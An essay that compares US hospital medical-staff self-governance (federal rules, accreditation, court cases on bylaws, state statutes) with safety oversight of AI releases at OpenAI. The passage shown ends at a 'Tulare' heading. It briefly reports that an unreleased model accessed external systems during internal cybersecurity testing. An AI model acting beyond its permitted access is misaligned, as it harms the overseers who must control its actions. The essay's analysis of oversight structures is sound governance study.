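# Hospital medical staffs as a model for independent safety authority over AI releases

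## How hospitals and AI companies divide authority

In a US hospital, the organised medical staff is the self-governing body of practitioners, mainly doctors, whom the hospital allows to treat patients. Its members write their own rules, choose their own officers and judge one another's competence. They answer to the hospital's board rather than to its day-to-day managers. AI companies also have staff who assess how dangerous a new model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. These staff work for the company whose product they judge, which raises the question of whether an employer can give its safety staff a power that it cannot take back when it matters. Hospitals have a century of experience with a version of this question.

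In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks from the company's models, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A hospital board that dissolved its medical staff would risk losing income from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare rules require every participating hospital to have an organised medical staff, but that requirement does not settle how much power the staff has. The same rules make the board legally responsible for the hospital's conduct, which casts doubt on the common claim that administrators "cannot override" the medical staff.

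### The parts of a hospital

The governing body, usually a board, is legally responsible for the hospital. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021) for governing bodies, the board appoints a chief executive, who manages the hospital with the help of other administrators. The medical staff is outside that chain of command. The rule on medical staffs in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) makes the staff accountable to the board for the quality of care and requires its head to be a doctor or, where state law allows, a dentist or podiatrist.

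This arrangement reflects how American doctors traditionally earned their living. The typical doctor ran a private practice and treated its patients at a hospital that did not employ the doctor but depended on doctors to bring patients in. Accreditors call such a doctor a licensed independent practitioner, which the Joint Commission's *Medical Staff (MS)* (2018) defines as someone whom the law and the hospital permit to give care "without direction or supervision". Federal rules still allow a hospital to admit patients only on the recommendation of a licensed practitioner, so an administrator can build a ward and set its budget but cannot admit patients to it alone.

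The idea of two separate spheres is older than the American rules. A British article of 1899, *The Relations of the General Committee and Medical Staff of a Hospital*, assigned general management to lay people and treatment to the doctors, and held that neither was subordinate to the other. American law instead makes the staff answer to the board.

The staff governs itself through its bylaws, the written rules on membership, officers, review and hearings. The members adopt the bylaws by vote, but the board must approve them before they take effect. Between meetings of the full staff, a medical executive committee, which must have a majority of doctors, acts on its behalf.

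Privileges are a hospital's permission for a named practitioner to perform named kinds of care there. A surgeon may hold privileges for hernia repair but not for heart surgery. Privileges are separate from staff membership, and a practitioner can hold them without being a member. Under the 2026 accreditation requirements (Joint Commission, 2025), hospitals must renew privileges at least every three years, and every new grant begins with a period of closer evaluation. In peer review, practitioners examine another practitioner's care. This can lead to limits on privileges or their loss, and hospitals must offer a practitioner facing either decision a fair hearing before a committee that includes impartial peers.

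Two sets of outside rules keep this structure in place. The first is the conditions of participation, the federal rules a hospital must meet for Medicare to pay it. The second is the standards of private accreditors, which inspect hospitals and accredit those that meet them. The Joint Commission is the leading accreditor. Its *Accreditation 360* (2025) explains to hospitals that the Commission renumbered its medical staff standards for 2026 but did not change its expectations.

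Doctors and accreditors describe a medical staff's authority differently. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest national association of doctors, holds that a medical staff has "inherent rights of self governance" and that the bylaws bind the board as much as the staff, a policy reprinted in its *Augmented Intelligence and Organized Medical Staff* (2024). The Joint Commission also calls the staff self-governing, but in the same chapter it gives the board "ultimate authority and responsibility" for care. Because the AMA represents doctors, its policy is partly a statement of what they want. The Commission's wording is closer to the federal rules.

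### From a surgeons' standard to a federal condition

The modern medical staff began with a complaint about hospital records. From about 1910 Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, argued that hospitals should follow up their patients to learn whether treatment had worked, and that their records were too poor to allow it. The American College of Surgeons, a professional association, made Codman chair of a committee on hospital standards in 1913, the year it was founded, according to the College's *The “Minimum Standard” Document*. In its first three years, the College itself rejected 60 per cent of applicants for fellowship because their case records were too thin to show whether they were competent, according to McGeary's *Medicare Conditions of Participation and Accreditation for Hospitals*, a history published by the Institute of Medicine in 1990.

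In December 1919 the College adopted its one-page Minimum Standard, which required a hospital to have an organised staff of competent, licensed medical graduates. The staff had to write rules for the hospital's professional work, but the board had to approve them, so the staff's self-government was limited from the beginning. The staff also had to meet at least once a month and regularly review the care in each department from the patients' records. Horty Springer (2021), a health law firm, traces American peer review to this programme.

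At first, only 89 of the 692 hospitals that the College's surveyors visited met the standard. McGeary dates the visits to 1919, while *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy* (Jacobs, 2026) dates them to 1918. The College had no legal power over the hospitals that fell short, but the share of hospitals with an organised medical staff rose from 20 to 90 per cent by 1935. In 1951 the College joined with associations of physicians and hospitals to found what is now the Joint Commission, and handed its programme over to the new body.

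The 1965 law that created Medicare made the private standard that surgeons had written for hospitals a condition of federal payment by 1966. The law required participating hospitals to have medical staff bylaws, among other things. It also treated a hospital with Joint Commission accreditation as meeting nearly all the federal requirements, an arrangement known as deemed status. About 60 per cent of hospitals already had that accreditation. Officials had a few months to draft conditions of participation for the others, and they modelled them on the Commission's standards, which the law mostly forbade them to exceed.

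Doctors and hospitals thus had much influence over the rules that governed them. As late as 1990, associations of doctors, hospitals and dentists filled 21 of the 24 seats on the Commission's board. Congress had already intervened in 1972, when it let the government set higher standards and inspect a sample of accredited hospitals. In the first year of these inspections, 107 of 163 hospitals lost their deemed status. The figure is weaker evidence against medical staffs than it looks, because more than half of the faults the state inspectors found concerned the fire code, and the Commission's own surveyors had found more faults in medical staffing and records than the inspectors did.

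A more serious weakness was what the rules measured. Government advisers on the 1966 conditions, quoted by McGeary, wrote that such standards define "a certain capacity for quality and not quality itself". Inspectors could check that a medical staff met every month and kept minutes of the cases it discussed, but they could not tell from the minutes whether the discussion had changed anyone's practice. In the 1970s the Joint Commission's own surveys showed that much of the review by medical staffs was informal and subjective, and often failed to find or resolve problems in care. In 1986 the government dropped many detailed requirements about committees and added a separate condition on quality assurance, but kept the medical staff itself. A law that only required AI companies to have a safety body would have the same weakness, because a company could comply just by holding meetings.

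### The parts of an AI company

Like a hospital, an AI company has a board and a chief executive. Its counterpart to the medical staff is the safety function, the people who assess a model's dangers and the safeguards against them. They do most of their work before the company releases a model to people outside it. Testers try to establish what harm someone could do with the model, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards would prevent it.

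At OpenAI, the findings go into one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which governs this process, sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

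The "Critical" threshold matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. AI companies use their own models for programming, research and other work, sometimes well before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. Someone who had authority only over releases could not have acted on that incident.

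OpenAI writes the framework and can revise it. Laws have begun to affect such documents. In May 2026, the company published a companion text, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as going beyond what those laws require, and the parts that do so are voluntary commitments.

### Four kinds of power

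People in a hospital or an AI company can have four kinds of power over a decision, which are hard to tell apart when everyone agrees. They can advise, by giving an opinion that the decider is free to ignore. They can propose, by making a formal recommendation that the decider then accepts or rejects. They can block something that others want to do, or they can decide the matter themselves.

The head of a hospital's medical staff advises the board. Federal rules require the board to consult him or her about the quality of care periodically during the year, but the board can then do as it likes. For a time the rules also required a member of the medical staff to sit on the board, which would have given doctors a share in its decisions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, removed that requirement in 2014 and informed state inspectors in *Hospital Governing Body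 and Medical Staff* (2014). The outside specialists whom OpenAI consults about severe risks are advisers in the same sense as the head of a medical staff.

In hospitals, the medical staff examines the credentials of each candidate for appointment to the staff and sends the board a recommendation. The board makes the appointment "after considering" it. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A proposal is stronger than advice because the decider has to respond to it, but a determined decider can still reject it.

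Doctors can block their hospital's owners in at least one matter the owners care about. If a company that owns several hospitals wants to merge their medical staffs, the federal rule gives each hospital's staff a vote, and a majority can keep that staff separate. This power is narrow because it protects the staff's own structure and does not cover the safety of particular treatments. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* when the company announced the arrangement in 2024.

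The right to make a recommendation can amount to a power to block. Hospitals sometimes grant a practitioner temporary privileges, such as to meet an urgent need for care. Under the Joint Commission's requirements, the chief executive grants them on the recommendation of the president of the medical staff, and cannot do so if the president declines to recommend. In an ordinary appointment, the board must consider the staff's recommendation but need not follow it. The power of an AI company's safety group that makes recommendations likewise depends on whether management may go ahead without a favourable one.

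A body has a release veto if it can block a release and management alone cannot reverse that decision. An override occurs when a higher body, such as the board, sets aside a veto or a recommendation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, because the leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's committee formally has one, but its members are directors rather than the employees who test the models.

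## Which clinical decisions the medical staff controls

Whether an administrator can override the medical staff depends on the decision and on whether "administrator" means the chief executive or the board that appointed them. Federal rules divide most decisions about doctors between the staff and the board. Under those rules, the chief executive manages the hospital but has no part in judging who is fit to practise there.

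### How federal rules divide the work

Two sections of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations divide responsibility between a hospital's board and its medical staff. Under section 482.12, the board decides which categories of practitioner may join the staff, appoints its members, approves its bylaws and holds it accountable for the quality of care. Under section 482.22, the staff must examine each candidate's credentials and periodically appraise its own members. The bylaws must include the criteria for granting privileges and a procedure for applying them.

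These provisions have been stable. The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, a July 2025 table that matches federal requirements to accreditation standards, repeats the 2021 wording on appointments, bylaws and accountability. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) updated its manual for hospital inspectors in January 2026. CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists no changes to section 482.12, and the only change it lists for section 482.22 is revised guidance about assessing patients before outpatient procedures. The update therefore did not change the explanation of the relationship that CMS gave inspectors in 2014.

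That explanation, in CMS's *Revised Guidance Related to New & Revised Hospital Governing Body* (2014), describes "a system of checks and balances" in which the board and the medical staff each have their own areas of authority. The board decides which kinds of practitioners are eligible. If it wants nurse practitioners on the staff and state law permits them, federal rules do not let the doctors block the decision. The medical staff then applies the criteria to each candidate. It must review the candidate's licence, training, experience, references and requested privileges, and it may not base its recommendation on a specialty certificate alone. The board "must rely on the medical staff" for this review before making the final decision.

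A board can relax this requirement for telemedicine. If a specialist at another hospital treats its patients by video, the board may let its own staff rely on that hospital's assessment of the specialist instead of doing their own. The staff still makes a recommendation, but bases it on evidence the other hospital gathered.

The rules are less clear about whether the board needs a favourable recommendation or merely a recommendation. The better reading is that the board must have the staff's recommendation but can decide against it. For ordinary appointments, the regulation requires the board only to consider the recommendation, and the CMS guidance adds that the board then "takes final appropriate action". Another passage in the guidance supports the stricter reading. It allows a hospital to give privileges to practitioners whom state law keeps off the medical staff "as long as such privileges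 are recommended by the medical staff" and the board approves. Read literally, this passage would let the staff block those privileges by refusing to recommend them. But it concerns an unusual group, and CMS labels it as information only, which means inspectors may not cite it against a hospital.

The staff has firmer control over its own leadership. CMS tells inspectors that the leader whom the members choose can be removed only as the bylaws and staff rules provide. The board must consult the leader, or someone the leader designates, in person or by a live link, and CMS expects it to do so at least twice a year. If the leader asks for an urgent meeting about the quality of care, the hospital must be able to show that the board responded appropriately. Federal rules therefore give a chief executive who dislikes what the leader tells the board no power to replace the leader or take the leader's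 place in these meetings.

### Seven decisions compared

Federal rules set a minimum, and state law and a hospital's bylaws can add to it. The table sorts seven common decisions by the power the medical staff usually has over each.

| Decision | What the medical staff can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a doctor | Propose, after examining credentials | The board |
| Granting privileges | Propose; its president can block temporary privileges | The board, or the chief executive for temporary privileges |
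| Suspending a doctor | Propose a lasting suspension; impose an emergency one if the bylaws allow | The board, for a lasting suspension |
| Setting clinical standards | Propose bylaws and rules; block a few changes | The board, by approving or rejecting the rules |
| Treating one patient | Limit in advance what each doctor may do; review the care afterwards | The treating doctor, with the patient's consent |
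| Closing a service | Advise | The board |
| Buying equipment | Advise, and help to draft the spending plan | The board |

Under federal rules, the medical staff comes closest to a veto when it sets clinical standards. Before surgery, a qualified practitioner must normally complete a full medical history and physical examination, no more than 30 days before the patient's admission or within 24 hours after it. Since November 2019, the amended Code of Federal Regulations has let hospitals use a shorter assessment for some outpatient procedures, but only if the medical staff chooses to adopt a policy identifying the patients concerned. The policy must be based on nationally recognised guidelines and on factors such as the patient's age, other illnesses and level of anaesthesia. An administrator who wants to move patients through the surgical unit faster therefore cannot introduce the shorter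 assessment without the staff's agreement. The staff's rules also need the board's approval.

The staff has less power over what the hospital buys. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a hospital to plan its capital spending for at least three years and to give details of each purchase of land, buildings or equipment above $600,000, or above a lower threshold if the state sets one. A committee representing the board, the administrators and the medical staff prepares the plan under the board's direction. The doctors on the committee can argue for a new scanner, but the rule doesn't give them a majority or a veto.

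The two federal sections also do not require a vote of the medical staff before a hospital closes a maternity ward or an emergency department. Section 482.12 expressly allows for hospitals without emergency services, where the board must make sure that the medical staff has written procedures for assessing emergencies, starting treatment and referring patients elsewhere. Closing a department may affect more patients than any single appointment to the medical staff, but the rules leave it to the board as a question of which services the hospital offers.

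### A surgeon with too many complications

Appointments follow a set path from the staff to the board. The process for cases against a doctor already on the staff is less fixed, because sections 482.12 and 482.22 do not mention suspension. CMS tells inspectors only that the staff and the board must both enforce the staff's requirements, and that practitioners must receive the protections in the bylaws. Most of the procedure therefore comes from state law, accreditation standards and each hospital's bylaws.

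Suppose a bowel surgeon's patients have serious complications twice as often as colleagues' patients do. A nurse, another doctor or an administrator can raise the concern, or the medical staff can find the pattern when it periodically appraises its members. The rate alone does not show poor care, since the surgeon may take the hardest cases. The head of the surgical department, usually a member of the medical staff, may decide that the mix of patients explains the figures and drop the matter. An administrator who disagrees cannot act alone to limit the surgeon's privileges, but can take the figures to the executive committee or the board. The board can then demand an explanation, because it must hold the staff accountable for the quality of care.

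If the concern looks serious, it goes to peer review. Surgeons with relevant experience read the records of individual cases and ask the surgeon under review to explain decisions they would not have made. In a small hospital, the only qualified colleagues may be the surgeon's partners or competitors, so the hospital can send the records to outside reviewers. The reviewers may find that the care was sound, suggest training or a period of observation, or conclude that the surgeon should stop performing some operations. They can refuse to criticise the surgeon even if the administrators want them to. Their conclusion does not by itself change the surgeon's privileges.

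The medical executive committee usually receives the findings, although federal rules do not require a hospital to have such a committee. The committee can reject the findings, agree on voluntary steps with the surgeon, or recommend that the board restrict or revoke privileges. A recommendation to restrict privileges normally gives the surgeon a right to a hearing before the board acts. If the committee recommends nothing, the case may end there unless the board takes it up.

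In an emergency, such as when the surgeon seems to be a danger to the patients on next week's list, the bylaws commonly let a few named people, such as the president of the medical staff or the chief executive, suspend privileges at once. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, the main federal law on peer review, allows a hospital to suspend first and hold the hearing later where delay may put someone's health in imminent danger. A hospital that does this can keep the Act's protection against claims for damages. An administrator may therefore be able to stop a doctor from practising without waiting for other doctors to agree. This power usually lasts only briefly, because the bylaws require the executive committee to decide within days whether to continue the suspension.

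The case ends with the board, which can accept the committee's recommendation, reject it or send it back for more work. If the committee recommends only monitoring but the board wants to end the surgeon's right to perform bowel operations, many bylaws send the dispute to a joint meeting of directors and doctors. If they still disagree, federal rules leave the board responsible for the hospital and give the staff no power to block its decision. State law may give the staff some of that power. California, for example, requires the board to give great weight to the judgement of the staff's peer review body. The surgeon may also sue if the board ignored the bylaws, although states differ on whether bylaws bind the board like a contract.

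The opposite disagreement is easier for the board. If the committee wants to revoke the surgeon's privileges and the board thinks the evidence is too weak, the board can leave the privileges in place. The surgeon can keep operating, though colleagues do not have to refer patients to him or her. The staff's strongest formal response is to present the evidence again through the leader whom the board must meet.

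In practice, the board depends on the doctors more than its powers suggest. Few directors can tell from an operating record whether a leak after bowel surgery was due to bad luck or poor technique. A board that distrusts its reviewers can pay for an outside opinion, but it must still choose between doctors' opinions. Overriding the staff is safest when other doctors have told the board that the staff is wrong.

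### One doctor and one patient

The staff's collective authority is separate from a doctor's clinical judgement. The staff decides, subject to the board, which rules a surgeon works under and which operations he or she is fit to perform. When a patient arrives with a tumour, the surgeon decides whether to advise an operation, and the patient decides whether to have it. The executive committee does not vote on the matter, though it may criticise the decision later. A colleague who has never examined the patient has no general right to direct the treatment.

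Several federal rules reflect this personal responsibility. Every Medicare patient must be under the care of a doctor or, within limits, another listed practitioner such as a dentist or podiatrist. The hospital must have a doctor on duty or on call at all times. State licensing laws prohibit people without a licence from practising medicine, so an unlicensed chief executive cannot lawfully choose a patient's operation, even if the bylaws allow it.

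This independence is much stronger when doctors refuse to give a treatment than when they want to give one. A surgeon who thinks an operation is too dangerous can decline to perform it, and the administrator cannot do it instead. But operating requires a theatre, nurses and instruments, all of which the hospital controls. Administrators can therefore change what happens to patients without giving a clinical order, for example by cutting an operating theatre's hours or the number of nurses on a ward. They can also try to change which doctors make the decisions.

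### Limits on corporate control of medicine

American states have an older rule against some of these indirect methods. The corporate practice of medicine doctrine limits the control that non-doctors and the companies they own can have over medical work. Health Capital Topics' *Oregon Bans Corporate Control of Physicians* dates the doctrine to the 19th century and describes it as a ban on corporations practising medicine or employing doctors. *State Spotlight*, from CHIR, a health policy centre at Georgetown University, defines it more narrowly, as a requirement that licensed clinicians own for-profit medical practices. States also differ on whether corporations may employ doctors.

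Under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, California generally prohibits hospitals from employing doctors to treat patients. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1997, in *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center*, that the doctrine does not prevent a licensed hospital from employing them. Other states enforce it weakly or not at all. Despite the doctrine, hospitals and other corporate entities employed almost 80 per cent of American doctors in 2024, according to Georgetown CHIR. The typical member of a medical staff is now much less independent of hospital management than the private practitioner for whom the system was built.

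Companies also found a way to comply technically with the ownership rule. In the "friendly physician" model, a doctor owns the practice on paper, while a management services organisation takes over its assets and runs its business under contract. The organisation is nominally a supplier to the practice, but it chooses the owner, who may live in another state and never treat the practice's patients.

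Oregon prohibited this model in June 2025 through SB 951, which bars management companies from owning a majority of a medical practice or exercising ultimate control over it. *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026), by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group critical of private equity, lists the powers that the law treats as signs of control. They include hiring and firing, staffing levels, schedules, pay, billing and clinical standards. Few of these look like medical decisions, but a company that sets how many doctors work a night shift also determines how long each can spend with a patient. The law took effect in January 2026 for practices and management companies formed after June 2025, and older ones have until 2029 to comply. No state agency is responsible for enforcing it, so someone with a grievance has to sue.

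Emergency doctors in Lane County were the first to do so. On February 3, 2026, PeaceHealth, a non-profit hospital system, told Eugene Emergency Physicians that it would let the group's contract expire, according to the group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The group had staffed emergency departments in the county for 35 years. PeaceHealth planned to replace it with a new practice tied to ApolloMD, an Atlanta company. The new practice's sole owner was an Illinois doctor affiliated with ApolloMD. PeaceHealth justified the change by citing the strain on its largest emergency department, where it expected more than 80,000 visits in the year, up from about 55,000 in 2024.

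Federal rules gave the medical staff no vote on this plan. They make the board responsible for services a hospital buys under contract and let it choose the contractor. The doctors' power came from the state law. Witnesses testified that ApolloMD and the new practice had no written contracts with each other, and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink". PeaceHealth gave way on the fifth day of hearings and began negotiating a three-year contract with the local group for two hospitals, according to *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan* (2026) by OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster.

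The outcome is weaker evidence for the law than its supporters suggest. The parties settled before the judge ruled (Michigan Public, 2026), so no court has yet decided how far the law reaches. PeaceHealth also risked being unable to staff its emergency department, because all 41 of the group's doctors and physician assistants had signed an agreement not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days after their contract ended. More than 6,800 people had signed a petition supporting them. A hospital in that position may have to compromise even when the law is on its side.

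Oregon's law is also aimed at management companies, and the bill published by the Oregon Legislature excludes hospitals and their affiliated clinics from its definition of a management services organisation. The settlement left a third PeaceHealth hospital, in Florence, employing emergency doctors directly. The law that helped the doctors against an outside company would therefore help them much less in a dispute with the hospital's own administrators.

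California's SB 351, in force since January 2026, sets a similar limit. It prohibits private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgement of doctors and dentists, and from controlling matters such as clinical staffing and the choice of medical equipment. In a case about another management company, California's attorney general pointed the court to two contract terms. One let the company replace the doctor who owned the practice, and the other kept the doctor from replacing the company without risking the practice. Someone who can be removed at will may have full formal authority and still be afraid to use it.

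Other states are moving in the same direction, though more cautiously. Six states enacted nine laws on private equity and other investors in healthcare in 2026, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* (2026), but legislators narrowed or shelved many of the strongest proposals. In September, a group of congressional Democrats introduced a federal version of Oregon's ban. The bill had poor prospects while Republicans held the Senate, according to OPB's *Oregon lawmakers introduce federal bill to end ‘corporate America’s chokehold’* (2026).

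### The version of "cannot override" that is true

An administrator without a medical licence cannot lawfully decide how to treat a patient, or make a doctor perform an operation that the doctor thinks wrong. This restriction protects individual doctors more than the medical staff as a body. The staff's collective control is weaker. Administrators cannot appoint a doctor or grant ordinary privileges on their own, and the board can do so only after the staff has examined the candidate and made a recommendation.

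Federal rules let a hospital's board reject a medical staff recommendation after considering it, so the staff does not have the final say. The board can also refuse to approve the staff's rules, close a service or choose different contractors, subject to state law and the hospital's bylaws. The closest hospital parallel to clearing an AI model for release is deciding that a practitioner is fit to treat patients, and the medical staff can only make recommendations on that question.

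## Whether a hospital board can rewrite the staff's rules

A medical staff's bylaws set out most of its powers, including its right to examine candidates and choose its own leaders. If the board can change the bylaws on its own, it can remove a power before a dispute in which the staff would have used it.

A power is entrenched if the body it restrains cannot abolish it alone. For example, a legislature can repeal an ordinary law by majority vote, but it usually needs a larger majority or other people's agreement to remove a right from the constitution. A medical staff's powers are entrenched if the board cannot replace the bylaws, remove the staff's officers or recognise a different staff by its own vote.

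Federal rules require the staff to adopt the bylaws and the board to approve them, which suggests that neither can act alone. But Medicare's inspectors are the main enforcers of those rules, and their strongest penalty, ending the hospital's Medicare payments, would hurt doctors and patients as well as the board. Medical staffs have therefore also relied on contract law, state statutes and the standards of private accreditors. A contract gives doctors a promise they can enforce in court. A statute can stop the board from withdrawing that promise, and an accreditor can penalise the board for breaking it even if nobody sues.

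### Bylaws as a contract

Most American courts that have considered the question treat medical staff bylaws as a contract between the hospital and its doctors, according to Hsu's *Contracts* (2016), a law review note. A contract needs consideration: each side must give the other something it did not already owe. Courts that reject the contract view usually reason that state law already requires hospitals to have bylaws, so a hospital gives its doctors nothing new by adopting them.

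Some of these courts enforce bylaws anyway. A federal court in Georgia held in 1992 that a hospital had to follow the procedures the law required it to create, and the Missouri Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2008. Under the Georgia ruling, a doctor could win back lost privileges but could not recover damages.

In 1976, the South Dakota Supreme Court ruled for the medical staff of St. John's hospital in a case against the hospital's board. The board had amended the bylaws without the staff's approval, which the bylaws required. The court held that the bylaws were a contract that the board and staff could amend only together, and declared the board's changes void.

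Twenty-five years later the same court sided with the board in *Mahan v. Avera St. Luke's* (opinion on FindLaw). Avera St. Luke's was the only full-service hospital within 90 miles of Aberdeen, South Dakota. Its neurosurgeon left in 1996, and most candidates to replace him did not want to compete with an orthopaedic surgeon who also operated on spines. Around the same time, some orthopaedic surgeons on the hospital's staff decided to build their own day surgery centre. In the centre's first seven months, the hospital lost 1,000 hours of operating theatre use.

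In June 1997 the board, without consulting the medical staff, closed the staff to new applicants for three spinal procedures and to new orthopaedic surgeons, apart from two it was recruiting itself. The surgeons' group recruited a spine surgeon, John Mahan, the following year despite the closure, and the hospital refused to give him an application form.

The trial judge ordered the hospital to consider Mahan for privileges, ruling that the "spirit" of the staff's bylaws left such questions to the staff. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one. The majority compared the hospital's corporate bylaws to a constitution and the staff's bylaws to the statutes under it. The corporate bylaws let the board delegate to the staff only the evaluation of professional competence, but here the board had made a business decision, without judging Mahan's competence. It wanted to protect a profitable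 service that helped pay for unprofitable ones such as the maternity ward. The surgeons did not challenge the hospital's exclusive contracts for radiology and emergency care, which kept out other doctors in the same way.

The dissenting judge thought the board had in effect amended the staff's bylaws without the vote they required. The bylaws set professional and geographical conditions for new members but no economic ones. The majority did not overrule the 1976 decision, and it agreed that the bylaws were a contract. After *Mahan*, however, a South Dakota board that wants to avoid a staff vote has a good reason to present its plan as a business decision. The case was a poor test of the principle, because the surgeons owned a business that competed with the hospital and wanted the hospital to let a new colleague use its operating theatres.

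### The two-thirds rule at Avera Marshall

In *Medical Staff of Avera Marshall Regional Medical Center v. Avera Marshall* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a more direct conflict. Avera Marshall, a non-profit hospital in south-western Minnesota, belonged to the same Avera Health system as the hospital in Aberdeen. Its medical staff bylaws required a two-thirds vote of eligible members to enact a change. In January 2012 the board told the staff that it had approved new bylaws. The chief executive said that individual doctors could comment, but that the board would accept no comments from the staff as a body and would not put the changes to a vote. The staff voted anyway in March and rejected the changes, but the new bylaws took effect on May 1.

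Credentialing Resource Center's *Minnesota Supreme Court sides with medical staff* (2015) reported the staff's lawyer as saying that the new bylaws let the administration appoint new members on its own approval, interfered with the choice of the staff's leaders and removed the staff's say in patient care. The hospital explained the bylaws differently. About half the doctors on the staff worked for a competing medical group, and the hospital complained that those doctors held a three-to-one majority on the medical executive committee. It also said that the committee's chair had excluded the chief executive from meetings and that the committee was failing to carry out credentialing and peer review. The doctors disputed parts of this account.

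The court decided two questions in the doctors' favour. It held that the staff could sue in its own name under a 1947 state law on unincorporated associations, and that the bylaws formed an enforceable contract between the hospital and each member. Before appointing a doctor, the hospital had no duty to let that doctor practise there, and the doctor had no duty to follow the bylaws, so each gave the other something new. The doctors had also asked whether the board could change the bylaws without the two-thirds vote, but the majority did not answer and sent the case back to the trial court.

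Justice Barry Anderson, joined by the chief justice, would have let the board rewrite the staff's rules. He thought there was no contract, because state law already required both sides to have bylaws and the hospital had shown no intention to be bound by them. The staff bylaws described the staff as "subject to the ultimate authority of the Board of Directors", and their section on amendments preserved the board's general authority. The corporate bylaws, which he considered the higher source of authority, allowed the staff only to recommend changes.

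In Minnesota, patients can sue a hospital for negligently giving privileges to an incompetent doctor. Anderson's practical argument was that a board that had to answer for these decisions also needed the power to fix a committee that was making them badly. The majority objected that his reasoning would let hospitals ignore bylaws that the law required them to have. Both points have merit, but a board can describe almost any staff that opposes it as dysfunctional, and it is not a neutral judge of whether the staff really is.

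The trial judge then ruled for the board and called the dissent "well-reasoned and persuasive". The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in *Steven T. Meister, M. D., John Does v. Avera Marshall* (2016). The appeals judges accepted that the staff bylaws were a contract but read the two-thirds rule as applying only to changes the staff proposed. They reasoned that the staff could otherwise veto the board's proposals and would no longer be subject to the board's ultimate authority. The staff bylaws also provided that the corporate bylaws would prevail if the two conflicted.

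The doctors argued that a contract one side could rewrite was illusory. The court replied that a contract can be valid even if one side has the right to end it, so long as each side has given the other something of value. The doctors' lawyer said they might appeal again, according to the Marshall Independent's *Appeal affirms ruling in Avera Marshall lawsuit* (2016).

The doctors had thus won the right to sue over bylaws that the board could replace. That right still has some value, because a board must follow the bylaws until it changes them, for example by giving a doctor the hearing they require. But it offers little protection against a board willing to change the bylaws first.

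Better drafting might have produced a different result. Anderson accepted that a staff could bargain for bylaws that expressly gave it enforceable rights. In Minnesota, the two-thirds rule would also have needed to cover the board's own proposals, and the corporate bylaws would have needed a matching limit. But hospitals can bargain too. Myers, Asp and Snelson (2015), three lawyers writing for Minnesota doctors, warned in *Hospital medical-staff bylaws* that a hospital might ask its staff to accept bylaws that denied that a contract existed.

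An AI company could create the same problem by giving its safety team a veto "subject to the authority of the board". The board could then change or remove the veto, even if employees could enforce the rest of the document that grants it. A commitment to an outsider, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, is harder for a board to withdraw than a promise to its own staff.

### California's self-governance law

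California protects medical staffs by statute. State law makes it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to practise in a hospital that has five or more doctors but no self-governing staff. This puts indirect pressure on hospitals by threatening the doctors they depend on. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1456* (2004) went further and listed what self-government includes, in a new section 2282.5 of the Business and Professions Code.

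Under that section, the staff sets and enforces the criteria for membership and privileges. It also sets the clinical standards for its own quality reviews, including its analysis of patients' records. It chooses and removes its officers, so a board cannot settle a dispute by replacing an officer who disagrees with it. The staff may collect dues and use them to hire its own lawyer. The hospital's lawyers represent the hospital, so a staff without money would have to face them without a lawyer of its own. Doctors at the University of California need approval from the university's governing regents to hire a lawyer, though the regents may not unreasonably refuse it.

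The staff also initiates and adopts its own bylaws. The board must approve them, but it may not unreasonably withhold approval. A Minnesota board can reject the staff's draft and enact its own, while a California board that rejects a draft may have to give a judge a good reason.

If the two sides disagree about these rights, they must first meet and try in good faith to settle the matter. If reasonable efforts under the bylaws fail, the staff can then ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The section expressly lets a medical staff go to court as a body, which is the question that divided the Minnesota judges.

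In findings that precede the new section, the legislature declared that the board keeps final authority but may use it only "with a reasonable and good faith belief" that the staff has failed in a substantive duty concerning the quality of care. A board that took over the staff's work "precipitously, unreasonably, or in bad faith" would violate the staff's rights. The legislature added that no statute can define bad faith precisely, because it depends on the facts of each case.

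This gives the staff more than an advisory role but less than a veto. The board can override the staff for a serious failure but not for an inconvenient opinion. The test has two weaknesses. It appears in the legislature's findings and not in section 2282.5, where the enforceable rights are, so a court may treat it as a guide to interpretation. The board also decides first whether the staff has failed, and the staff must then persuade a court to reverse that decision.

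### Tulare

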